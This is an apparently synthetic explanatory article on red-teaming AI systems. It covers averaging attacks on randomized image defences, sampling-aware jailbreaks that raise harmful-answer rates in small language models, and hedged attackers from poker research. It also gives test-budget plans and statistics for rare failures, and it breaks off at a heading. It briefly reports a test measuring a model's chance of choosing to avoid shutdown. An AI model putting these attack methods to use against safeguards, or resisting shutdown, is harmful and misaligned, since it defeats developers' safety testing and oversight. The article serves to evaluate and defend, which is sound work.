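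*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) went further. It averaged up to 128 runs per step, corrected errors in how earlier attacks had calculated the direction of each change, and counted repeated submissions. Robust accuracy fell below 17.2 percent. Averaging was only one of these changes, so it does not account for the whole drop, but much of the robustness originally measured was clearly due to weak attacks.

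#### When averaging fails

Averaging over a target's random variations works best when the same attack succeeds on most of them. Suppose a target behaves like version A half the time and version B the other half. One attack succeeds 60 percent of the time on A and never on B, and another does the reverse. Either attack would succeed 30 percent of the time overall. An attacker that follows the average of the directions toward these two attacks may settle on a compromise that succeeds only 10 percent of the time on each version.

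Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, prove that averaging over two groups of variations does worse than aiming at one of them if the best attacks on each are far enough apart. Their method estimates which runs share a weakness and gives those runs more weight. In one comparison on DiffPure, a standard averaging attack left 41.0 percent of images correctly labelled in every repeated test, while their method left 35.2 percent.

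They also repeated the test without any attack. DiffPure labelled 91.0 percent of ordinary images correctly on average, but only 76.6 percent correctly every time. So some failures in a repeated test would occur even without an attacker, and a tester needs this baseline to know how much the attack contributed.

### Hidden weakness or real protection?

If fixing the randomness makes an attack succeed more often, the randomness may have been hiding a weakness, or it may have been really protecting the target. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, try to separate these explanations by giving the attacker the same random numbers that the defence will use. They count the robustness that remains as genuine and attribute the rest to randomness making the attack harder. The table shows the share of images that their diffusion defences labelled correctly.

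| Test images | No attack | Attack with fresh randomness | Same attack with averaging | Attack with known, fixed randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) | 86.0% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 67.2% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

By this measure, randomness accounts for about 48 of the 71.9 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacker recovered only about a quarter of those points by averaging.

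Liu and Wei explain why averaging misses so many failures. Attacks fitted to different sets of random numbers pointed in almost unrelated directions. When they tailored an attack to one fixed set and tested it on another, the defence still labelled 77.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They therefore regard averaging as a kind of transfer attack, in which the attacker trains on the average of many versions of the target but faces only one. In this respect, a random target behaves like a population of different targets, and an attack that works on one may not work on the others.

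Whether the hidden failures matter depends on what the adversary knows and how many times it can try. If the software uses a fixed or guessable seed, the adversary can predict the random numbers, and 23.7 percent is the relevant figure. If the adversary can't predict them and has only one try, the randomness provides real protection, but 59.3 percent is only an upper bound because a better attack may exist. With many tries, the p^N argument applies and the protection decreases.

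Lucas and colleagues' 67 percent with fixed noise is much higher than Liu and Wei's 23.7 percent. The two projects used different attack programs, which may explain some of the gap. Another possible reason is that Lucas and colleagues treated the noise added at the start as the only random part of DiffPure, although its cleaning process can add noise too. Liu and colleagues tested a diffusion defence with noise in both stages and found that it lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew both sets of random numbers.

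#### Letting the target vote

A defender can make a random target less erratic by running it several times and taking the majority answer. Kassis and colleagues found that this restored some of DiffPure's robustness, but they then built an attack that also defeated the voting version. Similarly, when Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change.

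Voting helps only if the target is usually right. If an attack succeeds 10 percent of the time, it succeeds in a majority of five independent runs only 0.9 percent of the time. If it succeeds 60 percent of the time, that rises to 68 percent. Voting therefore makes frequent failures more reliable, and so easier for an attacker to learn. Hägele and colleagues also point out that voting is often impractical for AI agents, because they usually can't undo an action and try again.

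### Repeated tries against language models

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a language model's randomness matters under attack. Attacks that search for a better prompt had typically ended with a single answer from the target, which always chose the most likely next word. Beyer and colleagues instead drew many random answers to each attack prompt, which raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same amount of computation.

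The table shows results for one standard method of optimising prompts on 100 harmful requests. An attack counts as successful if at least one answer is harmful.

| Target | Success with one answer | Success with 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after starting a harmful answer | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

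Gemma appears safer than Llama 3.1 when each model gives one answer per prompt, but less safe when each gives 50. A difference in how erratic the models are can produce such a reversal. Suppose one target always fails on the same 20 percent of requests, and another fails on every request 10 percent of the time. The first looks worse after one try per request, but after 50 tries it has still failed on only 20 percent of requests, while the second has failed on nearly all of them. The Gemma and Llama models tested were small, and Beyer and colleagues had not checked whether the result holds for larger ones.

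Their results also indicate how much learning adds to repetition. When the original harmful requests were sent to Llama 3.1 8B without any attack, 46 percent of them got a harmful answer within 50 tries each, and 65 percent did within 1,000. Optimised prompts reached 84 percent with 50 answers each. An attacker can therefore find better attacks on an erratic target, and a tester who only repeated the requests would have missed many of its failures.

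Still, some attackers that appear to learn may succeed mostly by luck. Beyer and colleagues compared the prompts from each stage of five attack methods, giving every prompt the same number of tries. Only one method consistently improved on its starting prompts, and a second did so to a lesser extent. The other methods' successes may come more from the extra tries or from a strong starting prompt. Testers can check for this by giving the starting prompt as many tries as the whole search used.

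One attack in the study tried to make the target's answers more varied instead of pushing them towards a particular harmful reply. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded 29 percent of the time with one answer, compared with 37 percent for the usual approach. With 50 answers, it succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent. An attacker that judged each prompt by a single answer would probably have discarded this attack.

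Removing the randomness exposed failures in image classifiers but hid them in language models. Fixing a classifier's random seed let the attacker fit its attack to one version of the target, whereas a language model that always chooses the most likely next word tends to refuse. A low temperature does not make a language model fully deterministic. Across five runs at temperature 0, Larsen got identical answers for 73 percent of requests from Llama 3.1 8B and 18 percent from Qwen 2.5. Larsen thinks small rounding differences in the hardware are the likely cause.

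### Testers usually have fewer tries than adversaries

Erratic behaviour usually misleads a tester more than it misleads an adversary, because a tester has to divide their tries among many possible failures, while an adversary can use every try on one.

Wang and colleagues show in DiffHammer that this also biases estimates. They prove that an unbiased estimate of how often a target survives M tries requires testing each attack at least M times. With fewer tests, the usual estimate tends to be too optimistic. For example, a target that survives a given attack 90 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten tries. But a tester who tried many such attacks once each, and assumed that ten tries would all go the same way as the first, would estimate a survival rate of 90 percent. Wang and colleagues found that testing each image once overstated DiffPure's ten-try robustness by 17.9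 percentage points.

A target that fails erratically is safer than one that fails every time if the attacker has few attempts or can't easily tell which ones worked. A bank might lock an account after one suspicious message, or an attacker might have a single chance to plant a file that an AI agent will read. Success is easy to recognise when the target prints a secret, but hard when it makes a bad decision with no obvious sign.

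An erratic target may also look safer than an equally vulnerable but steadier one, because an attacker that trains for the same number of tries on each may make less progress on the erratic one. None of these studies tested this by training attackers on copies of one language model that differed only in how randomly they answered.

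## Which targets and which attackers should a test include?

Erratic targets look safest to testers who stop early, so allowing more tries is part of the remedy. The rest depends on how testers use those tries. The best-supported choice is to train the attacker on the system that people will use. Practising on other targets, hedging, adding noise to the attacker and including very simple attackers can help when that training gets stuck or rests on a wrong assumption, but each leaves fewer tries for the main search.

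### Train on the deployed system

A system's failures depend on its settings as well as its weights. Rewording a game greatly changed how often GPT-4o-mini bluffed, and small open models answered harmful requests less consistently at higher temperatures. The training target should therefore have the deployed product's instructions, tools and sampling settings. If the tools can send email or spend money, the tester needs harmless copies of them that otherwise behave the same way.

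An attacker can lose much of its success when its target changes only slightly. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, built attackers for seven programs that play limit hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes. They usually recorded 5 million hands of a program's play, estimated how often it took each action in a simplified version of the game, and calculated a best response to that estimate. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. Against S1239, the attacker built for it won 106 thousandths of a small bet per hand, and the attacker built for S1399 won 75. A tester who used only the second attacker would have missed about 30 percent of the known weakness.

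The main drawback is that the tester has to repeat the training after every important update. An attacker trained directly against a strong target can also fail to make progress, so some Go attackers were trained against easier versions first.

### Practise on targets with different faults

Training against a mix of targets rewards the attacker for learning more than one attack, which is why OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many targets. The mix can include targets of different strengths, such as an earlier version of the product or one with less safety training. A tester can also vary how noisy the targets are by changing the sampling temperature.

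Averaging over the mix can still bring back the original problem. In the earlier example of a robust and an erratic target, attack 1 worked 5 percent of the time on both, while attack 2 worked 60 percent of the time on the erratic target and never on the robust one. An attacker that trains on each target half the time averages 5 percent with attack 1 and 30 percent with attack 2. If it can't tell the targets apart, training pushes it towards attack 2, and it finds no failures in the robust target. If it could tell them apart, it would average 32.5 percent by using the better attack on each. The attacker should therefore be able to send a few messages first to work out which target it faces, and the tester should score each target separately.

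Any choice of practice targets is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who simulate drivers with level-k models face the same problem. *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes* (2022) argues that these models include too few kinds of driver, and fills in a continuous range between the levels. *Act to Reason* (2021) notes that real drivers adapt to one another, which a fixed level cannot represent.

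A tester can check whether a mix of targets is broad enough by keeping some targets out of the attacker's training. The mix was too narrow if the attacker does well on the targets it trained on but does much worse on the held-out targets than an attacker trained directly on them. The held-out targets should include some from other developers, because closely related models may share most of their failures.

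### Hedge against a wrong model of the target

An attacker may have a model of its target without fully trusting it. Johanson and colleagues proposed the *restricted Nash response* for this situation. The attacker supposes that the target follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible against the attacker. Write m for the model's strategy and w for the target strategy that is worst for the attacker's strategy α. The attacker chooses α to maximise

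p × u(α, m) + (1 − p) × u(α, w)

This is equilibrium play at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1. The table gives the results for rock-paper-scissors, with "always rock" as the model.

| p | Attacker plays rock / paper / scissors | Average if the target always plays rock | Average against the worst target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
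| Above 2/3 | always paper | 1 | −1 |

When extra rock makes up less than one third of the target's play, the rational part can cancel it out, so the attacker has nothing to gain by leaving equilibrium. In the middle range, the attacker gets two thirds of the possible winnings while risking one third of the possible loss.

An attacker needs more confidence to exploit a milder flaw. If the model plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, the attacker plays the equilibrium strategy until p reaches 2/3 and always plays paper only above 8/9. A hedged attacker with a cautious p may therefore ignore a mild flaw even when its model is correct.

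Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss earns more against the model than the one the attacker chooses. If one did, it would have a higher weighted sum, and the attacker would have chosen it instead.

#### What happened when the model was wrong

The researchers then played hedged and unhedged attackers against all the programs. For each hedged attacker, they chose p so that a perfect opponent could win only about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand from it. The table gives some of the attackers' winnings in the same unit.

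| Attacker | Against S2298 | Against S1239 | Against S1399 | Against A60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged, built for S2298 | 33 | 42 | 50 | −50 |
| Unhedged, built for S1399 | −46 | 75 | 118 | −48 |
| Unhedged, built for A60 | −377 | −359 | −305 | 2,170 |
| Hedged, built for S2298 | 31 | 77 | 76 | 72 |
| Hedged, built for S1399 | 6 | 105 | 112 | 66 |
| Hedged, built for A60 | −9 | 37 | 39 | 582 |
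| Near-equilibrium program | 17 | 70 | 68 | 93 |

The first row comes close to showing directly that an attacker trained against a strong target can miss a weak one's failures. S2298 plays near equilibrium, and the attacker built for it won 33 against it. The same attacker lost 50 to A60, a failed experimental program that loses 2,170 to an attacker built for it. A tester who used only the first attacker would have rated A60 safer than S2298.

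Hedging turned that loss of 50 into a win of 72 and barely reduced the attacker's result against S2298. But 72 is about 3 percent of what the specialised attacker won from A60. The hedge prevented a bad result against an unexpected target, but the attacker did not learn that target's particular mistakes.

Hedging helped much more when the target changed only slightly. The hedged attacker built for S1399 won 105 from S1239, about as much as the unhedged attacker built for S1239. This suggests hedging could help an attacker keep working through small updates to its target. Hedging reduced winnings most against the weakest program, A60, from which the hedged attacker built for it won only about a quarter as much as the unhedged one.

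A red-teamer has less reason to hedge than a poker player, because a failed attack in a test usually uses up only one attempt. The red-teamer can therefore choose a high p, or run hedged and unhedged attackers side by side.

#### Approximating the hedge

Calculating a restricted Nash response means solving a modified version of the game, which took Johanson and colleagues less than a day for their simplified poker. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot developed a version that samples parts of the game and learns faster in smaller games, described in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014). Neither calculation is feasible for a language model. A tester could approximate a restricted Nash response by training the attacker against the frozen deployed system in a share p of the rounds, and against a copy that keeps learning to resist it in the rest. The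 extra work is training this second target. In the Goofspiel experiment described earlier, training on a similar mixture worked slightly better than training on the noisy opponent alone.

A single p may also be too crude, because the tester may have seen thousands of the target's answers to one kind of message and none to another. Johanson and Bowling's later method, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, lets the attacker's confidence vary with the amount of data available for each decision.

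#### Assuming rational play only later on

Some attackers use a model of the target for the next few moves and assume perfect play after that, because planning the whole game would take too much computation. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) shows that this can hide a failure completely. In the paper's smallest example, a game of Battleships on a two-by-two board, the target always shoots at the top-left corner last. An attacker can win every time by hiding its one-square ship there.

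An attacker that looked ahead only one or two of the target's moves scored 0.25, no more than the value of the game. When it looked three moves ahead, it scored 1.00, the maximum. The researchers' method scored 1.00 at every depth because it also uses the model to estimate what happens after the look-ahead ends.

They repeated the comparison in Leduc hold'em. Against a scripted player that gives up in the second round once it can no longer raise, the older method earned 1.0 and the new one 4.2. Against 1,000 randomly generated players, the two methods earned 2.48 and 2.54. Assuming that the opponent would play rationally later reduced earnings only slightly when mistakes were spread through the game, but greatly when the worst ones came late. An attacker that abandons a conversation because a chatbot's first few refusals are firm could miss a similar failure on the tenth message.

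The new method still worked when the target's behavior was slightly noisy. In a larger version of Battleships, the target usually neglected one corner but shot at it 5 percent of the time. The attacker identified the best hiding place in all 100 trials when it simulated the rest of the game five times for each possible position, and in 83 trials when it ran only one simulation per position.

#### Switching attackers during a test

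A tester with several trained attackers also has to divide the budget among them. Johanson and colleagues used a rule called UCB1, which Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, explain. It tries every attacker once, then always picks the one with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of tries and n is the number this attacker has had. Suppose one attacker has succeeded in 8 of 80 tries and another in none of 20. Their scores are 0.44 and 0.68, so the second gets the next try despite its record.

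Johanson and colleagues gave this rule four attackers, each built for a different program, and ran matches of 1,000 hands. With unhedged attackers, the rule won more on average against the four familiar opponents than the near-equilibrium program did, but only because it won so much from one weak opponent. It did poorly against two programs that other people had developed. With hedged attackers, it won more from those two programs than the near-equilibrium program did. These results are good evidence for testing on held-out targets, because the average over familiar ones made the unhedged attackers look better than they were.

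UCB1 is designed to maximize successes, so in red-teaming it could end up repeating one reliable attack. A tester who wants to find many different failures should give full reward only when an attack finds a new kind of failure.

### Vary the attacker's own rationality

An attacker, like a target, can be a quantal responder. In the invented example above, an attacker that trained only on the robust target would abandon attack 2. If it instead chose by the logit formula, with the success rates of 5 and 0 percent as payoffs, then at λ = 44 it would still use attack 2 in one attempt out of ten, often enough to expose the erratic target. At λ = 200, it would use attack 2 in only about one attempt in 22,000.

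Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, train sturdy simulated robots against an adversary whose rationality changes during training. The adversary pushes a robot while the robot learns a task such as walking. It chooses among pushes using a version of the logit formula with a temperature α, the inverse of λ. The temperature starts very high, so the pushes are almost random, and then falls towards zero as the adversary approaches full rationality.

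The training program controls how fast α falls. It draws temperatures from a probability distribution and moves that distribution towards zero in small steps, as long as the robot's expected performance stays above a set threshold. The robot therefore learns the task before it faces an opponent strong enough to stop it learning anything.

Reddi and colleagues tested the method on 15 control tasks. They froze each robot and trained a new adversary against it. In a separate test without an adversary, they changed conditions such as mass and friction. The table compares three training methods with ordinary training without an adversary.

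| Adversary during training | Performance against a new adversary | Performance under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational from the start | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force gradually increases | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Rationality gradually increases | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Increasing the adversary's rationality worked much better than increasing its force, so starting with an easy adversary does not fully explain the benefit. In a maze, a four-legged robot trained this way also reached its goal in wind four times as strong as in training.

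These results are about training targets, and they do not show that a noisy attacker finds more failures. For their final test, Reddi and colleagues trained an adversary against each frozen robot. A tester who wants a better attacker should reverse the roles and start with an easier target, as the researchers who attacked KataGo did.

Some evidence suggests that noise helps a player cope with unfamiliar partners. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026), players trained to choose noisily and avoid risk coped better with unfamiliar partners than players trained to seek Nash equilibria. One reason is that a small error in the estimated payoffs can make an equilibrium strategy change abruptly, whereas a noisy strategy changes gradually. But the experiments used coordination tasks, in which the players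 are not trying to make each other fail.

### Include simple attackers and ordinary users

Simple attackers usually find fewer failures than trained ones, but not always. Random opponents almost never won in two of the simulated robot contests, but they beat an old version of KataGo far more often than a fully trained attacker did. Random inputs take little compute, so a tester loses little by trying them.

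Simple opponents can also reveal a lot about how a target behaves. Before building their poker attackers, Johanson and colleagues had to watch each program play. They learned most per hand by matching it with a player that called and raised with equal probability, because this led the program into a wide range of situations. They needed considerably more hands when the program played itself or a near-equilibrium opponent. A red-teamer could similarly start with varied, simple messages and use the replies to decide where to search harder.

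Tests of driving software can miss failures when all the simulated drivers are too simple. These drivers are not hostile, but they can still expose the software's failures. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016) tested two automated driving programs on a simulated highway. When all the other drivers were level-0, meaning that they brake for the car ahead but never change lanes, neither program had a safety violation, which occurs when another car enters the automated car's safety zone.

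The researchers then used a mix of 10 percent level-0, 60 percent level-1 and 30 percent level-2 drivers, based on an experiment with people. With 20 cars on the road, one of the programs had a violation in 31.8 percent of its 200-second runs. Many violations occurred when two cars changed lanes at the same time. That program planned its moves as if every other car would keep its speed and lane, so traffic that never changed lanes could not expose this mistake.

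Different drivers can also expose opposite failures. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) simulated intersections without traffic lights. Groups of cautious level-1 drivers, who tended to yield, sometimes blocked one another, while groups of aggressive level-2 drivers, who expected others to yield, sometimes crashed.

The researchers used this traffic to adjust a driving program that yields to any car on a conflicting path within a set distance. They ran 2,000 simulations at each setting.

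| Distance at which the program yields | Cautious traffic | Aggressive or mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7.5 metres | Good | Poor, with many collisions |
| 7.5 to 11 metres | Worst | Worst |
| 11.5 to 13 metres | Good | Good |

A tester who simulated only cautious drivers might have approved a setting of 7 metres. But more caution was not always safer. In one run at 14 metres, the program stopped in a roundabout for a distant car, and a driver who expected it to keep going hit it.

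Random behaviour is a poor imitation of ordinary users. *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (2019) compared simulated drivers with real traffic data and found that level-k models matched human drivers better than a model that chose every action with equal probability. For a chatbot, a tester could use real users' messages, with their permission, and add scripted users who are confused or impatient.

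### Are models of irrationality necessary?

One could object that a good enough worst-case search on the real target makes all these models unnecessary. Exploitability depends on what the target does, so an attacker that found the best response to the target's behavior would find the worst failure whether or not the target was rational.

Experiments with human adversaries give this objection some support. In security games, a computer program decides how to guard several sites, and a person chooses one to attack. One method of planning for people's mistakes is to fit a quantal response model to them. Another, called MATCH, limits how much the defender can lose from an adversary's mistake, in proportion to how much the adversary gives up by making it. MATCH uses no model of behaviour.

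Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, report that MATCH did significantly better across more than 100 sets of payoffs. Researchers refitted λ with much more data in 15 cases that MATCH had clearly won, and MATCH still won. Choosing those cases favoured MATCH, but the result suggests that fitting λ better was not enough. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that expected payoff, on which the formula depends, does not drive people's choices.

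A second paper, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013), reversed the result with a better model, a quantal response model based on a different measure of how attractive each site is. It did better than planning for a perfectly rational adversary, even when the adversaries were security experts. It also beat MATCH, though by less, and its results improved when it had enough data. Modeling an adversary's irrationality can therefore help, but a poor model can do worse than assuming perfect rationality.

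Red-teamers have an advantage over those defenders because they can usually query the real target thousands of times. Direct search therefore deserves most of their budget, and guesses about the target's λ or reasoning level deserve little. But direct search is not enough on its own, because learned attackers often miss the true best response, and the poker experiments showed that different attackers can miss different weaknesses.

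Even a perfect best response may reveal only one failure. If one attack succeeds 60 percent of the time and an unrelated one 55 percent, an attacker that maximises its success rate will use only the first. A developer who defended against only that attack would leave the target almost as vulnerable as before.

The strongest argument against using many attackers is that each one gets fewer tries. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries will almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000. If ten attackers split those 10,000 tries equally and only one of them uses that attack, the chance falls to 63 percent. It therefore makes sense to add an attacker only if it searches in a clearly different way, and to stop giving it tries if it finds nothing new.

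### A test plan

No experiment has established the best way to divide the budget. A reasonable starting point is to spend about 70 percent on direct search of the deployed system, 20 percent on attackers with other training targets and 10 percent on simple attackers.

1. **Training target.** Train the main attacker on a frozen copy of the deployed system. Report the exact version, instructions, tools and sampling settings, and whether the system had already trained against this attacker.
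2. **Other attackers.** Train at least one more attacker on a varied mix of targets, and list them. Also run the main attacker's starting prompts, random variations and ordinary user messages.
3. **Query budget.** Report how many times each attacker queried each target, with separate totals for training and testing. Include failed tries, and give the starting prompts as many tries as the trained attacks.
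4. **Held-out targets.** Report success on each held-out target separately. For at least one of them, also train an attacker directly on it with the same budget, because the difference in what the two attackers find shows what the first one missed.
5. **Success against budget.** Plot the share of goals on which each attacker has succeeded at least once after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries. A single success rate can rank two targets in the wrong order if one is more erratic.
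6. **Failures found.** Retest every successful attack with new tries, and list the confirmed failures by type and by the attacker that found them.

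## How should rare failures that need no attacker be measured?

An attack success rate counts failures on inputs that an attacker chose. Most users aren't trying to make a system fail, but it can still fail them by chance on an ordinary request. How often that happens depends partly on what people ask:

ordinary failure rate = sum over all inputs x of [share of requests that are x] × [chance of failure on x]

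An attacker looks for inputs that are likely to cause failure, however rare those inputs are in ordinary use. Suppose one target fails 60 percent of the time on a string of characters that no ordinary user would type, and never fails otherwise. Another target has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any request. A good attacker would succeed 60 percent of the time against the first target and 0.01 percent of the time against the second. But if each target handled a million ordinary requests a day, the first would have no failures and the second about 100. To measure failures like the second target's, a tester has to sample requests in roughly the proportions users send them.

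### No failures in n runs

The simplest test is to run the system n times on typical requests and count the failures. If the failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so n runs without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

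| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand clean runs may sound reassuring, but they are consistent with thousands of failures a day.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. A system with 100 runs and no failures has an upper bound of 3 percent, while one with 100 failures in 10,000 runs has a measured rate of 1 percent. A developer who treated both figures as estimates would choose the second system, although the first might never fail. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that using such bounds in later calculations to be conservative can backfire.

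The rule also assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same prompt may not be. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* deals with the same problem in medical trials, where each child received several treatments and none had a bad reaction. With no reactions to analyse, the researchers couldn't tell how strongly one child's reactions would be correlated, so they calculated the bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

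Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. If the outcomes of runs on the same prompt are uncorrelated, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. If every run of a prompt gives the same outcome, the 1,000 runs count as only 100 independent ones, and the bound is 3 percent. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 1.6 percent. Measures of how erratic a target is, such as error-incoherence or the share of refusals that flip between runs, can help a tester choose between adding prompts and running each prompt more times.

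### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test with one answer per request can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 direct requests for harmful help, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained open models. They first took one greedy answer to each request, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and then 10,000 random answers at temperature 1. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

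| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232. With few answers per request, Llama 3.1 8B ranked as safer than Qwen2.5 7B because it gave harmful answers to fewer requests, but the ranking reversed after about 1,000 answers.

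The requests that never drew a harmful answer could still draw one. By the 3/n rule, if a request gets 10,000 clean answers, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

These figures show that many failures are too rare for the usual test to find, and that they can occur without any skill on the user's part. They don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because most users never send such requests.

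### Importance sampling

Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with *importance sampling*, a standard method for estimating the chance of rare events. They sample from an altered copy of the target that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. Write p(x) for the probability that the target gives answer x, q(x) for the probability that the altered copy gives it, and h(x) for the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. With k answers from the altered copy, the estimate is

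(1/k) × [sum over the k answers of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)]

Suppose the target has one possible harmful answer, which it gives once in 10,000 tries, and the altered copy gives it once in five. Each harmful answer from the copy then counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure. In 500 answers from the copy, the harmful one appears about 100 times, for a total of 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 0.0001, which matches the target's true rate. The typical error of such an estimate is about 9 percent. If the 500 answers came directly from the target instead, there would be a 95 percent chance that none were harmful.

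Direct sampling would need over a million answers to be as precise as this example. The reduction was much smaller with real models, where Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 direct answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. One reason is that a real model can word a harmful answer in many ways, and the altered copy makes some of them much more likely than others, so the corrections vary widely.

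#### Answers the altered copy never gives

The method is correct only if the altered copy can give every answer that the target can. Suppose the target also gives a second harmful answer 3 times in 10,000, so its true failure rate is 4 in 10,000. If the altered copy never gives that second answer, the estimate settles at 1 in 10,000, and more samples will not correct it.

An altered copy that gives the second answer very rarely is almost as bad. If it gives that answer once in 100,000 times, 500 samples have a 99.5 percent chance of missing it, in which case the estimate is again about 1 in 10,000. Otherwise, a single such answer counts as 30 failures and raises the estimate to about 6 percent, which is 150 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are too low.

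Angell and colleagues mix the altered copy with the original target, which keeps all of the target's answers possible. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the mixture that should give the least variable estimates. Even with this mixture, a kind of failure that the alteration does not encourage can be too rare to appear in the sample.

#### How far to trust the estimates

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct answers. However, the comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about failures much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling is also imprecise near that limit. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate of about 5 to 18 in 10,000.

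The researchers also estimated how often two of the models made things up or flattered the user, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer fault.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it on their own systems, but outside testers usually can't on closed ones. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering. They give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations but did not test them.

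### The next user will word it differently

A precise failure rate for one request may be a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. The rewordings often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent in the most harmful rewording. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

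A tester therefore has to estimate how failure rates vary across requests, including untested ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It measures the chance, however small, that each test request produces a particular bad answer, and extrapolates from the requests with the highest chances to untested ones.

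The forecasts assume that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the worst request's chance of failure by the same fraction, which is two thirds in the invented example below. The first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of requests | Chance of failure on the worst one | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | −6 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | −4 |
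| 10,000 | 0.2% | −2.67 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | −1.78 |

No request in this test fails more than once in 10,000 tries, but a deployment 100 times larger is forecast to include one that fails about once in 60.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Of their forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true worst case. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than a factor of ten.

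The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test requests, was too low 72 percent of the time. It relied on typical requests, which were a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

A second experiment is closer to ordinary use. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assist in fields such as sales or medicine, then gave it multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no instructions in the small test had raised that chance above 50 percent, the average error was 14 points. A developer would most need a forecast in these cases, because the test has not yet revealed a problem.

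Jones and colleagues found that the total risk across many requests could be high even when no single request was likely to fail.

#### When the forecasts would fail

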